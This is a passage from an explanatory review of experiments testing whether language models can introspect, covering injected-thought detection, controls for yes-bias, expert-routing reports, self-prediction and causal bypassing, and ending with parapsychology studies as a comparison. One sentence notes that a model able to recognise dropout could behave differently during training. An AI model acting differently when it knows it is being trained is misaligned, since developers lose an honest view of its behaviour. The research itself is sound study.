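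Suppose one model has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 60%, so its d′ is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. A second model has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, so its d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53. The second model misses more injections, but its answers are more informative.

A model that always says yes has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%. Because z(100%) is infinite, researchers first lower such rates slightly, for example to 99.5%. With equal numbers of injection and sham trials, both rates drop by the same amount, so d′ is zero. The base version of Gemma3-27B has a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 42%, so its d′ is about −0.05.

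### When the injection itself favours yes

Sham trials can reveal a model's general tendency to say yes, but not a bias towards yes caused by the injection, because nothing is injected in a sham trial.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found such a push in Llama-3.1-8B. They planted a concept while the model read an ordinary sentence, such as "The door opens slowly", and asked whether it detected an injected thought there. Before a model picks a token, it gives every candidate a score, called a logit. They counted a detection whenever the score for "yes", relative to "no", rose above its usual level. By that measure, the model detected up to 97.3% of injections, compared with 50% by chance.

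They then repeated the injections with factual questions like Lindsey's, to which the correct answer was no. At the setting that had produced 97.3%, the injection moved the scores towards yes by 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 on the factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. The apparent detection was therefore a general shift towards yes. The shift was too small to change the typical answer, because "no" had started 3.96 ahead.

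*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* reports the same correlation for the same model, using the control question of whether 1+1=3, but interprets it as confirmation that the model is genuinely sensitive to the injection. This is hard to defend, because if the answer about arithmetic moves in step with the answer about injected thoughts, the answer about injected thoughts provides no extra information. The paper adds that the shift on the control question averaged about zero, but rises at some settings and falls at others could cancel out in that average.

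Easy factual questions are also a weak control. A push that would change a model's less certain answers may not change its answer about whether people can breathe underwater. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues included questions that had clear answers but that their Qwen model often got wrong. Injections raised the probability of a yes by up to 25.8 percentage points on these questions, compared with up to 39.1 on questions about the injection, and barely changed it on easy factual questions. In several conditions, the probability shifted more on the questions the model often got wrong than on those about the injection.

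*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, by the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald, uses control questions that look much more like the real one. They asked models whether a different model had received an injected thought, whether the researcher had given them the feeling of having hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen3-235B reported feeling that it had hands 29% of the time at the highest injection strength and the layer where it detected the most injections. It answered yes to the cow question in 16.3% of its coherent replies.

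At that setting, the model still answered yes more often to the real question than to any of these. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald concentrate on the layers where the model's reports about itself stand out. This is a sensible way to find the effect, but choosing layers after seeing the results tends to make it look stronger than it is.

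### Questions that yes cannot answer

Another solution is to ask the model where the injection was. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked which sentence it was in. They repeated each trial with the injection in every position, so a tendency to pick the first sentence, or one on a particular topic, could not raise the score. At the best setting, the model was right 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

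The model could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy against 50% for guessing. Both abilities depended on injecting at an early layer and disappeared at later ones. So although the small model's yes answers were worthless, it did have usable information about where someone had changed its activations. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) also treats locating the change as a more specific test than a yes-or-no question.

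In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight open-weight models would choose a disturbed sentence whatever the question. They disturbed one of two sentences, then asked something ordinary, such as which sentence was about animals. A model that was drawn to the disturbed sentence would answer wrongly whenever the other sentence was correct. Every model had a range of disturbance strengths at which it could locate the disturbance and still get at least 95% of the ordinary questions right.

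### Clues in the visible words

In these location tests, the researchers read the model's answer from its first token, so it had no earlier words in its reply to draw on. A longer reply can contain clues, as when Claude denied detecting a thought and then mentioned the calm ocean. Lindsey's rule that a model must notice the thought before naming it helps, but a grader still has to recognise every word that might hint at the concept.

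A text-only observer is a more general control. Ferrara gives an unaltered second copy of the model the visible record of the run and asks it the same questions in the third person. The original model's report has to be more accurate than the observer's, not just better than chance. Suppose the planted concept is one of ten, the model names it 40% of the time, and an observer who reads the preceding text names it 35% of the time. The model is 30 points above chance but only five above the observer. The judges in New Zealand who matched remote-viewing transcripts using only the clues served as the same kind of control.

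A poor observer makes this test too easy to pass. Ferrara proposes using the best of three observers: a copy of the same model, a stronger model, and a classifier trained on visible outputs. The experiments used only the copy, and Ferrara acknowledges that a positive result would have required all three.

Lederman and Mahowald planted a clue in the text by replacing the model's usual reply to the instructions, "Ok," with the target word, such as "Bread." This caused no false alarms when they injected nothing, so the odd word alone was not enough to make the models report a thought. When they did inject the concept, the clue helped naming more than detection. Qwen3-235B's correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8% at the layer where it improved most, while the largest gain in detection was from 22.7% to 34.1%.

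### Labels that the prompt gives away

Some experiments ask a model about states that arise while it reads a sentence. The right answer may then be predictable from the sentence itself. Singh and colleagues re-examined two studies of this kind.

In the first, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) used sentences in which someone describes an action, sometimes one involving wrongdoing. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, to distinguish the sentences that involved wrongdoing from those that didn't. They then converted the probe's score for each sentence into one of two labels, showed the model a series of labelled sentences and asked it to label a new one. The models did well, which looked like evidence that they could monitor their own activations.

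But the labels largely followed whether the action was wrong, so a model could work out the pattern from the examples and judge the new sentence by its meaning. Singh and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on randomly shuffled right-and-wrong labels. This probe still measured something definite in the activations, but something unrelated to ethics. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B had scored well above chance with the original labels, but with the new ones they did little better than they would have by always giving the more common label.

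Ji-An and colleagues had also used labels based on the main ways in which activations varied from sentence to sentence, without any human judgement of right and wrong. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict these labels from the input alone. The classifiers received the numbers that represent each token before any layer processes them, averaged over the sentence. With the same number of examples, the classifiers typically matched or beat the models.

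The second study, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), concerned conflicting beliefs. For example, a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France reads a text saying the capital is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly each answer appeared across the model's layers, sorted the measurements into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Singh and colleagues tried to predict the level from just two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the misleading text.

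| Share of levels predicted correctly | Llama 3-70B, true answer | Llama 3-70B, false answer | Gemma 3-27B, true answer | Gemma 3-27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Classifier given "France" and "Rome" | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Classifier given "Paris" and "Rome" | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Always choosing the most common level | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

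The classifiers learned from 450 examples and the models from only 30, so the comparison is not a fair test of ability. But it does show that the names alone contain enough information to match the models' scores. Those scores are therefore not evidence that the models used their activations in some more interesting way, though they may have. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a better version of either test might find privileged access.

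Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a vector for the false answer and found that the model's prediction for that answer went up. Singh and colleagues reply that the model could be calculating its prediction from whatever represents "Rome" inside it, so changing the representation would change the prediction. The report would then depend on an internal state, but this wouldn't show that the model was monitoring that state.

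Concept injection avoids the problem with labels because the text is identical on injection and sham trials, so a classifier that sees only the input can't beat chance. Singh and colleagues accept that success on such a test demonstrates privileged access, but they question whether the model recognises that its internal states have changed or only detects that something is odd.

### An injected thought or an instruction?

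To find out, they added trials in which they injected nothing and instead prompted the model to be preoccupied with a topic. One version told the model that it was obsessed with the topic and that whatever it wanted to say was connected to it. The topics included apples, democracy and Zurich. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, using the layers and strengths at which each model did best.

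When the only possible answers were an injected thought or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B behaved much as Claude had in Lindsey's study, raising few false alarms and detecting a fair share of injections. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported anything. But Llama-3.1-70B also reported an injected thought on trials with the obsession prompt. That answer was defensible, since the only alternative was that nobody had done anything.

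The fairer test gave the models a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. None of them could reliably tell the two interventions apart:

- **Llama-3.1-70B** was near chance and chose "thought injection" disproportionately often. With a different wording, it divided its answers for real injections about equally between injection and prompt manipulation.
- **Llama-3.1-8B** had detected injections in the two-answer version, but now it guessed at random on both kinds of intervention.
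- **Gemma-3-27B** mostly answered that nothing had happened.
- **Qwen2.5-72B** reported an intervention of either kind at most 7.7% of the time.

This is good evidence that these models' reports of injected thoughts are not specific to injections. It's less clear that the models failed at introspection, because they could have recognised the obsession prompt just by reading it. A model that missed it may simply be bad at the three-way question. Singh and colleagues also note that some prompts probably produce almost the same activations as an injection, in which case no model could always tell them apart.

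*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar confusion in models that accept images. The researchers told Gemma-3-27B that an injected thought was separate from the picture, then asked it what it saw, whether it detected a thought and what the thought was. With a plain grey picture and a moderate injection, the model reported seeing the injected object in 22.7% of trials. Doubling the injection strength raised this to 51%.

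The reverse mistake also occurred. With a reworded prompt and nothing injected, Gemma-3-27B reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects. It reported "temptation" when shown an apple and "loyalty" when shown a dog.

### Detecting a disturbance without identifying it

Lindsey and most other researchers who tested random vectors made them the same length as the concept vectors, but Ferrara argues this is not a fair match. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so only about 1/64 of a random vector's length typically lies along any given direction. Most of the vector therefore misses the directions the model uses, and it disturbs the model less than a concept vector of the same length.

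An impact-matched random perturbation corrects for this. Suppose a concept vector changes the model's next-token probabilities by 0.10 on some measure of distance, and a random vector of the same length changes them by 0.01. The researcher lengthens the random vector until it also changes them by 0.10. If the model then reports both equally often, it is responding to the disruption and not to the concept. Ferrara properly matched the impact for only one of eight models, overshot on a second and used random vectors of a fixed length for the other six.

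Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a near-zero response to random noise, but they matched the noise by length, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks. The forum post *Introspection or confusion?* goes further and attributes the effect in several small models to noise or "confusion" caused by the injection.

Lederman and Mahowald addressed the question by examining models' wrong answers. They tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B on 821 concepts, including Lindsey's original 50. Neither model raised a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 sham trials, so its true false-alarm rate could have been almost 10%.

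| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Injections detected, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Detected and correctly named, at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Wrong names that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |
| Wrong names that were "dog" | 6.0% | 5.0% |

If a model had a faint sense of the content, some of its wrong answers should be close, such as "river" when the concept was "ocean". Instead, they were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words unrelated to the target. Qwen3-235B answers "apple" 97% of the time when asked to name a word, but only 2.4% of the time when asked to pick a random one. Such favourites cause the same problem as opals and salt did in the remote-viewing study of minerals.

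When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection just before the model replied, mentions of the right concept dropped sharply, but detection was much less affected. Correct names also tended to come later in a reply than wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects something unusual and then guesses, and that it guesses correctly only when the continuing injection pushes the right word into its reply.

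They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. The comparison fits, except that these models do seem to detect a real signal, while the shoppers had no idea that position had affected them.

### Telling one disturbance from another

Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed models without using concepts. They either set a random selection of the numbers in a model's calculations to zero and scaled up the rest (dropout), or added random values (Gaussian noise). Neither has any meaning that could push a model towards a related word. The researchers did this only while the model read a target sentence, not while it read the question.

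Most of the eight models reported a disturbance more often as its strength increased. When there was no disturbance, no model reported one more than 12.6% of the time. Identifying the kind of disturbance was harder. Two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, became more accurate on both kinds as the strength rose.

Their raw scores are easy to misread because Qwen3-32B usually answers "dropout" whichever disturbance was applied. At the weakest settings, it gave that answer on 95.8% of dropout trials and 95.6% of noise trials. At the strongest, the figures were 99.0% and 85.5%. If "dropout" counts as a hit on dropout trials and a false alarm on noise trials, d′ rises from about 0.02 to 1.27. The model's answers therefore became quite informative about which disturbance was applied, even though it was right on only 14.5% of the strong noise trials. When the labels were "masking" and "jitter" instead,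 it had little initial preference and identified strong noise correctly 86.7% of the time.

Each disturbance might push the model towards one label for reasons unrelated to its meaning. To test this, the researchers replaced the labels with 50 unrelated pairs, such as "X" and "Y" or "vanilla" and "chocolate". None produced the same pattern. The two Qwen models also learned less well from labelled examples when the labels were swapped, as if they already associated each word with the right disturbance.

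This goes beyond noticing that something is wrong. But the result comes from two models out of eight choosing between two options, and Fornasiere and colleagues can't explain how the models connect the words to the disturbances. The researchers think this ability could matter for safety. Developers sometimes use dropout in training but not afterwards, so a model that recognised dropout could behave differently during training.

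### How far the criticisms reach

Detecting a disturbance still gives a model information about an internal event, and Lederman and Mahowald call it introspection. Singh and colleagues disagree. They describe a model in which an injection makes the activations unusually large, and a component that responds to large activations makes the model more likely to say "my activations were altered". The report would be true and grounded, but the component need not represent anything about the model's own processing. They suggest testing such a model with large activations and no intervention, and with an intervention that doesn't change the size of the activations.

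Whatever we call it, a crude alarm could be useful to someone checking whether anyone has tampered with a model. The confusion with obsession prompts is a more serious problem, because an alarm that also goes off during strange conversations would be hard to act on.

Some models do name injected concepts correctly, and the injection's continuing effect on their output doesn't always explain it. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used the same injection with two prompts. When they asked Gemma-3-27B for the first word that came to mind, it gave the exact concept 3.3% of the time. When they asked about injected thoughts, it detected and named the exact concept 31.3% of the time. It raised three false alarms in 972 trials, and its success held up on 100 concepts that the researchers had not used to choose the settings.

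However, the model's success rate, counting close matches as well as exact ones, fell from 34.7% to 2.7% when the picture showed an unrelated object. None of the other models that could follow both prompts did better when asked about thoughts than when asked for any word. Qwen3-VL-8B detected 61% of injections but named only 3.3%, compared with 8.7% when asked for any word.

Results from open-weight models may not apply to the larger models that Lindsey tested. Hahami and colleagues allow that the ability might appear only at larger scales. Their injections made Llama-3.1-8B say yes to unrelated questions, while Lindsey's did not have this effect on Claude Opus 4.1. But Lindsey's unrelated questions were easy, and the random vectors were matched by length rather than by impact. Anthropic could run the three-way test that Singh and colleagues could not run on Claude, and could add impact-matched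 perturbations and questions as close to the real one as those about hands and cows.

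## Asking about states the model produces on its own

A model that passed every control for injected thoughts might still be unable to report anything about its ordinary processing. An injection can leave an obvious trace. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* describes a probe that had to find which of nine sentences had received an injection four times the usual size of the model's activations. On an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 37% of the time, against 11% for guessing. If the trace is there before any training, a trained model may be able to report it without any general ability to inspect itself.

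The alternative is to record something the model does anyway and ask about that. The researcher adds nothing, so the model can't succeed just by noticing that something is wrong. But a model's natural states depend on the text it reads, so someone with the same text may be able to predict them. How easily depends on the target. These examples run from the easiest to guess to the hardest:

| Target | How an outsider could get it right |
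|---|---|
| What kind of model it is | Read about language models |
| Whether it will change its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" | Study how it and similar models behave |
| The second letter of the answer it would give | Work out the likely answer |
| How much weight it gives to natural light in a flat, after training on random preferences | Look at many of its choices |
| Which part of layer 17 handled the word "cat" | Run the model and record it |

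### Which expert handled the word

Many recent models have layers containing dozens or hundreds of small sub-networks called experts. For each token, a router scores all the experts in the layer and sends the token through the few with the highest scores. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers and uses eight of them at a time.

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) asked models which expert a given layer had ranked highest for a given word. With 256 experts, a blind guess is right 1 time in 256. The answer does not appear in the conversation, and a model cannot work it out from common sense.

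Geiping compares this ability to proprioception, the sense of limb position. An arm has a position whether or not its owner feels it, and someone else can check where it is. Geiping's digital version similarly requires that the state exist independently of the report and that an observer with full access to the model be able to verify it. The text must not show the state directly, and the report must change when the state changes naturally, even if the text stays the same.

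Ordinary training never shows a model its own internal states, so it cannot learn which expert number goes with which state. Geiping therefore trained models to answer, first with fixed templates and then in conversations the models had partly written. Most of the results come from LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a small model with 32 experts per layer, where a blind guess is right 3.1% of the time.

Tart's five-digit number stayed the same all night, but this target can change while the researcher is training the model to report it. Every training step adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what its layers compute. Suppose layer 17 sends "cat" to expert 12 before training and to expert 30 a thousand steps later. If the researcher keeps using the old label, they are training the model to say 12, which is now false. The model can't find that answer in its current state, so it can only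 learn to infer from the text which expert used to receive such words.

To avoid this, Geiping took each label from the same run of the model that the training step was correcting. The routing shifted considerably during training, and where it had shifted, the trained model mostly named the current expert.

A model could also do fairly well by memorising the usual expert for each word. Geiping kept a lookup table of these usual answers, and gave a training example only a tenth of its normal weight if the table already answered it correctly. As a baseline in the final test, the table was right 19.0% of the time, while a model trained only on this question was right 71.7% of the time with template questions and 70.5% in conversation. On the template questions that the table got wrong, the model was right 70.2% of the time.

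This is good evidence against guessing from the word alone, but weaker evidence against guessing from the whole passage, because the table ignores the surrounding words, which can also affect the routing. A text-only observer trained on the same labels would be a harder baseline to beat, but Geiping's comparison does not include one.

### What the models did and did not learn

Geiping also asked about other internal quantities. Some questions were about the model's predictions for the next token, and others were about the predictions it would have made if it had stopped at an earlier layer. Geiping trained a separate model for each group of questions.

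| Question | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Which expert came second, third and so on? | 8.6% | 26.5% |
| What share of the routing weight went to the top expert? | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| What was the likeliest next token, apart from the one that followed? | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| How uncertain was the prediction? | 21.8% | 53.8% |
| From which layer on did the top prediction stay the same? | 40.2% | 42.1% |
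| What probability did an earlier layer give the token that followed? | 76.5% | 78.1% |

The model's highest score, 78.1%, is hardly any evidence of access, because the table scored almost as high. Geiping concludes that the models could not learn to report the routing share.

The ability to name the top expert carried over to longer conversations, including questions about which expert had handled a word in the model's previous answer about experts. But training on routing did not help with other kinds of self-report. The model became no better at predicting its own answers, and it detected only 1.2% of injected concepts. A model trained on next-token predictions reported an injected thought on 20.6% of trials with an injection and on 34.9% of trials without one.

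### Near ties

Computers store a model's activations with limited precision, and the rounding can differ slightly depending on whether the computer processes a passage alone or with others. When two experts have almost equal scores, this difference can change which one the router chooses. The text is identical in both cases, so nobody could work out the router's choice from it.

On these near ties, Geiping's model usually named one of the two leading experts but could not identify which had come first. This does not meet Geiping's requirement that the report should change with the state. The test is severe, though, because rounding affects less than 1% of the routing decisions in most layers of this model. A model would fail it whether it read the router's scores only approximately or worked out the likely experts from the text, so the failure doesn't show which of these the model was doing.

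Geiping also overrode the router and asked the models which expert had come first. After the second stage of training, models did better than chance with some of these changes, but not when a random expert replaced the top one. That failure is also hard to interpret, because sending a word through the wrong expert may damage what the model needs to answer.

Some philosophers and computer scientists would not call any of this introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) suggests that a shortcut to a single neuron's value intuitively would not count, because the state is too low-level. Geiping avoids the dispute by using a different word. A bigger limitation is that few people need to know an expert's number, and they are more likely to want to know what a model will do and why.

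### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict features of answers they had not yet given. For instance, a model might see a list of countries and have to give the second letter of the country it would name if asked to continue the list. The researchers then made that request in a separate conversation and compared the answer with the prediction.

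They trained Llama 3.1 70B on such questions about itself, and trained GPT-4o on the same number of questions about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's 31.8% of the time. If self-prediction relied only on the training examples, Llama should have had no advantage. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour raised its score only to about 35%. When the test was reversed so that both models predicted GPT-4o's behaviour, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama 36.6%, so Llama's earlier advantage was not just due to greater capability.

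Next, they changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Afterwards, GPT-4o's predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

The advantage had limits. Models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character. Llama was also slightly worse than GPT-4o at predicting whether hints or follow-up questions would influence Llama's answers (74.5% against 76.5%). Binder and colleagues suggest that a model succeeds by silently working out its answer and then extracting the second letter. That would explain the failures on reviews and stories, which are too long to work out in advance. It would also mean that a model can predict its answer without knowing why it would give it.

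A model might also predict itself best simply because no other model is as similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test to separate similarity from privileged access. They measured how strongly each of 21 open-weight models preferred one sentence to another using the probabilities it gave them:

preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

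If a model assigns "The cats are asleep" ten times the probability of "The cats is asleep", its preference is the natural log of 10, or about 2.3. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English, and compared the strength of its answers with its own measured preferences and with those of every other model.

The answers correlated only weakly with measured preferences, never above 0.25. Some of the models differed from each other only in the random numbers used to start their training, and each one's answers matched the other's preferences about as well as its own. The researchers also found no advantage for a model's own preferences in a second experiment, where models chose between possible next words, including in nonsense text.

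Song and colleagues point out that Binder and colleagues did not control for similarity in this way. Both results can be right, because only Binder's models had been trained to predict themselves. But training does not reliably produce an advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that two small models trained on claims about their own behaviour did no better than models trained on the same claims about someone else. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage, and attributes success at least as much to the explaining model's general ability.

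In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 predicted how other models would behave from records of their past behaviour. Its predictions were more accurate (a correlation of 0.28) than those the models made about themselves from the same records (0.19). To find out how a model will behave, it is therefore probably better to check its record before asking it.

### Preferences nobody wrote down

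An outsider can often predict a model's behaviour because its preferences are ordinary. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) prevented this by training GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on random preferences. They invented 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and +100 for five attributes.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are +80 for natural light and −40 for ceiling height, and that each flat has a score from 0 to 1 on both. A flat with 0.5 for light and 0.2 for height is worth 80 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.2 = 32. A flat with 0.4 and 0.9 is worth −4, so Macbeth chooses the first one. The models were given 50 such choices for each character but never the weights.

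The researchers asked the models in new conversations how heavily they weighted each attribute, so the models could not work out the answer from their earlier choices. Their stated weights correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, without this training, gave weights that correlated with the trained models' choices at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense cannot explain the result.

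The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, not far below the best results for people. The training also improved reports of preferences that nobody had instilled, where GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71.

This is strong evidence that the models can accurately report preferences they learned only from examples. But Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices might also have given the models a tendency to describe those preferences correctly.

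### Accurate but ungrounded

Morris and Plunkett (2025) explain in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* why this possibility is so hard to exclude. Suppose a researcher trains a model to take risks, and it then calls itself risk-seeking. The training may have instilled the taste for risk and, separately, the statement "I am risk-seeking". In that case the report is accurate but not grounded in the taste for risk, because the model would go on making the statement even if that taste disappeared.

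Researchers try to test whether a model's report depends on its internal state by changing the state and checking whether the report changes too. This doesn't work if the change can reach the report by another path. For example, training a risk-seeking model to be cautious might separately change its taste for risk and its description of that taste, and the two would still match. The researcher needs a change that can affect the report only through the state.

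Morris and Plunkett thought detecting an injected thought was the only existing test that met this requirement, because a vector for capital letters has nothing to do with the idea of being injected. They later added a note saying that even this test might not meet it. One way it could fail is if injections push the model towards yes on every question, as they did with a small Llama model.

They care about grounding because a stored statement may stop being true in situations unlike those in training. A model that had learned to call itself cautious might still say so in a new setting where it was behaving recklessly. A grounded report should change with the behaviour.

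Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem directly in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, using targets small enough to change precisely. They trained models to report quantities such as how active a particular neuron was at a given word. On new text, the reports closely matched the real values. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value while the model was running, the reports in most positions did not track the new value, especially for neurons in later layers and words far from the question. The models had evidently learned to estimate the value from other signals that usually accompanied it.

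The researchers then included such replacements in the training, so that estimating from the surroundings would give wrong answers. After this training, the reports followed the replaced values much more closely. They also became slightly more accurate about natural values, with the largest gains on unfamiliar material such as Bengali text. The ability extended to new positions in a text, but not to neurons or layers left out of the training.

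Tang and colleagues accept a report as faithful only if it passes both tests, matching natural values and tracking replaced ones. A model that passes only the first is using some other clue, and one that passes only the second may just be detecting an anomaly. Geiping's models were not trained with replaced experts, which may partly explain why they failed when a random expert replaced the top one.

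### Comparing how a model chooses with how it reports

Nobody can yet reset a model's preference, such as a liking for natural light, as cleanly as the value of a neuron. Atkinson and colleagues therefore looked for parts of the model that produce both its choices and its description of them. If the same parts produce both, the description is more likely to depend on the actual preference.

They repeated the experiment with random preferences on open-weight Qwen3 models. The 32-billion-parameter model was already choosing well while its reports were still poor, but the reports improved later in training (from 0.25 to 0.83). Much smaller models learned to choose just as well, but their reports never became accurate, and two of them tended to report the opposite of the truth.

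The improvement seems to depend on where the model stores its preferences. When the researchers removed the trained changes layer by layer, they found the preferences five or six layers earlier in the version that reported them accurately. They also trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model that could not report its preferences, and its reports became much better. Training only later layers did not have this effect. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a preference has to appear early enough for the layers that produce words to use it.

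They then tried to identify accurate reporters without reading their reports:

1. Take the earlier and later versions of the 32-billion-parameter model. Add a small set of new weights to each and train those weights on one new character. Both versions then choose well, but only the later one reports accurately.
2. Turn the new weights up gradually from zero, and score how much each part of them contributes to the choice.
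3. Score the same parts for their contribution to the report.
4. Calculate how similar the two lists of scores are.

The measure of similarity is the cosine, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

For example, suppose three parts score (3, 1, 0) for choosing. If they score (3, 0, 1) for reporting, the cosine is 0.9, because the same part scores highest in both tasks. If they score (0, 1, 3) for reporting, the cosine is 0.1.

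The average similarity over 32 pairs was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. The researchers also checked that the scores identified parts with a real effect. They switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the other task's behaviour returned. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same amount.

The method could in principle work on a report in a language nobody understands. But the two groups' scores overlap, so we can't yet use it to judge a single model. A low score is also ambiguous, because the model might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but ungrounded.

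The scores might also reflect some other effect of longer training, because all the accurate reporters were built on the later version of the model and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version. To avoid this problem, the researchers also compared 100 characters within the earlier version alone. Reports tended to be more accurate for characters with higher similarity scores, but the correlation was only 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375).

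## Deciding what a failed test shows

A missed target can mean that the ability doesn't exist, or that the test was a poor way to detect it. People who believe in the ability tend to prefer the second explanation, and they are sometimes right. But if an explanation works equally well for every failure, no result can count against the claim.

### The case against the laboratory

In June 2026 Weiler and colleagues published a defence of this kind for out-of-body perception. They argue that researchers have mostly put inexperienced people in sterile rooms and asked them to find things that matter only to the researcher. Some people report that they can leave their bodies at home but struggle to do so in a laboratory. A laboratory could plausibly have this effect, since many people who fall asleep easily at home lie awake in a sleep laboratory.

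They name five factors that could suppress perception. Each leads to a prediction that could turn out to be wrong:

| Factor | How it might suppress perception | A prediction that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mental and emotional state | Time limits and nerves prevent deep relaxation | People who rate themselves as relaxed beforehand score higher |
| Relationship with the researcher | People who feel no trust cannot enter or sustain the state | Scores rise when participants first get to know the researcher |
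| Researcher's intention | Participants sense that someone is judging them | Sympathetic researchers get higher scores than sceptics with the same automated test |
| Skill | Beginners cannot control the experience | Practised people score higher than beginners |
| Purpose of the experience | A playing card on a shelf means nothing to someone who feels drawn elsewhere | People do better when something they care about lies beside the target |

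Weiler and colleagues consider purpose the most important. They point to near-death experiences, in which people often lose interest in everyday obligations and feel drawn to the people and places they love. So they suggest that participants bring an object that matters to them, which the researchers would place beside the target in randomly chosen trials. If people leave their bodies, the object should draw them to the target.

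Suppose a computer draws one of ten pictures for each session and separately decides whether to include the object whose effect is being tested. In 50 sessions with the object, guessing would give five correct answers on average, and ten or more in only about 2.5% of such experiments. If the object raised the true success rate to 30%, the experiment would produce ten or more correct answers about 96% of the time. Fewer than ten would be strong evidence against an effect that large, but would not rule out a true rate of 15%, which would produce fewer than ten about 79% of the time.

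Some existing results are hard to reconcile with this argument. Miss Z had electrodes on her head and a random number as her target, yet hers is the best-known apparent success. Anyone who counts her result as real perception can't also hold that sterile rooms and meaningless targets generally prevent it.

Lack of interest also explains why people give no answer better than it explains why they give a wrong one. Someone who felt drawn to another realm should say that they never looked at the target. But in the 2026 Brazilian trial, eight people who felt they were out of their bodies gave descriptions of the target, and the correct picture was not the best match for any of them.

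To allow for wandering attention, researchers could ask each participant whether they saw the target, and set aside every session in which the answer is no. They need to ask before anyone looks up the target, because if they asked only after a miss, they would excuse misses while still counting lucky hits.

### Sceptical and sympathetic experimenters

The claim about researchers' attitudes has been tested more directly. Richard Wiseman, a sceptic, and Marilyn Schlitz, who believes the evidence for psychic ability, had each studied whether people can sense an unseen person staring at them. Wiseman found no effect, while Schlitz got positive results. *Experimenter effects and the remote detection of staring* describes the separate experiments they then ran in the same place with the same equipment.

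In Schlitz and Wiseman's first two joint studies, Schlitz's sessions gave significant results and Wiseman's did not. *Of two minds* (Schlitz, Wiseman and colleagues, 2006) reports that a third study failed to repeat this. The paper suggests that either the earlier effect was real and something about the new study disrupted it, or the earlier results came from luck or unnoticed flaws. Supporters of the first interpretation could test it by naming what they think disrupted the effect, then checking whether removing it brings the effect back.

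Psi Encyclopedia's *Psi Research in the United Kingdom* describes another test, in which Caroline Watt and a colleague trained strong believers and strong disbelievers to run the same psychic experiment. The believers obtained significant results, while the disbelievers' results were at chance. This difference fits the suppression argument, but it would also appear if believers gave more hints or made more favourable recording errors. Having a computer choose the targets and record the answers would remove most of those possibilities while still letting the experimenter be warm or cold.

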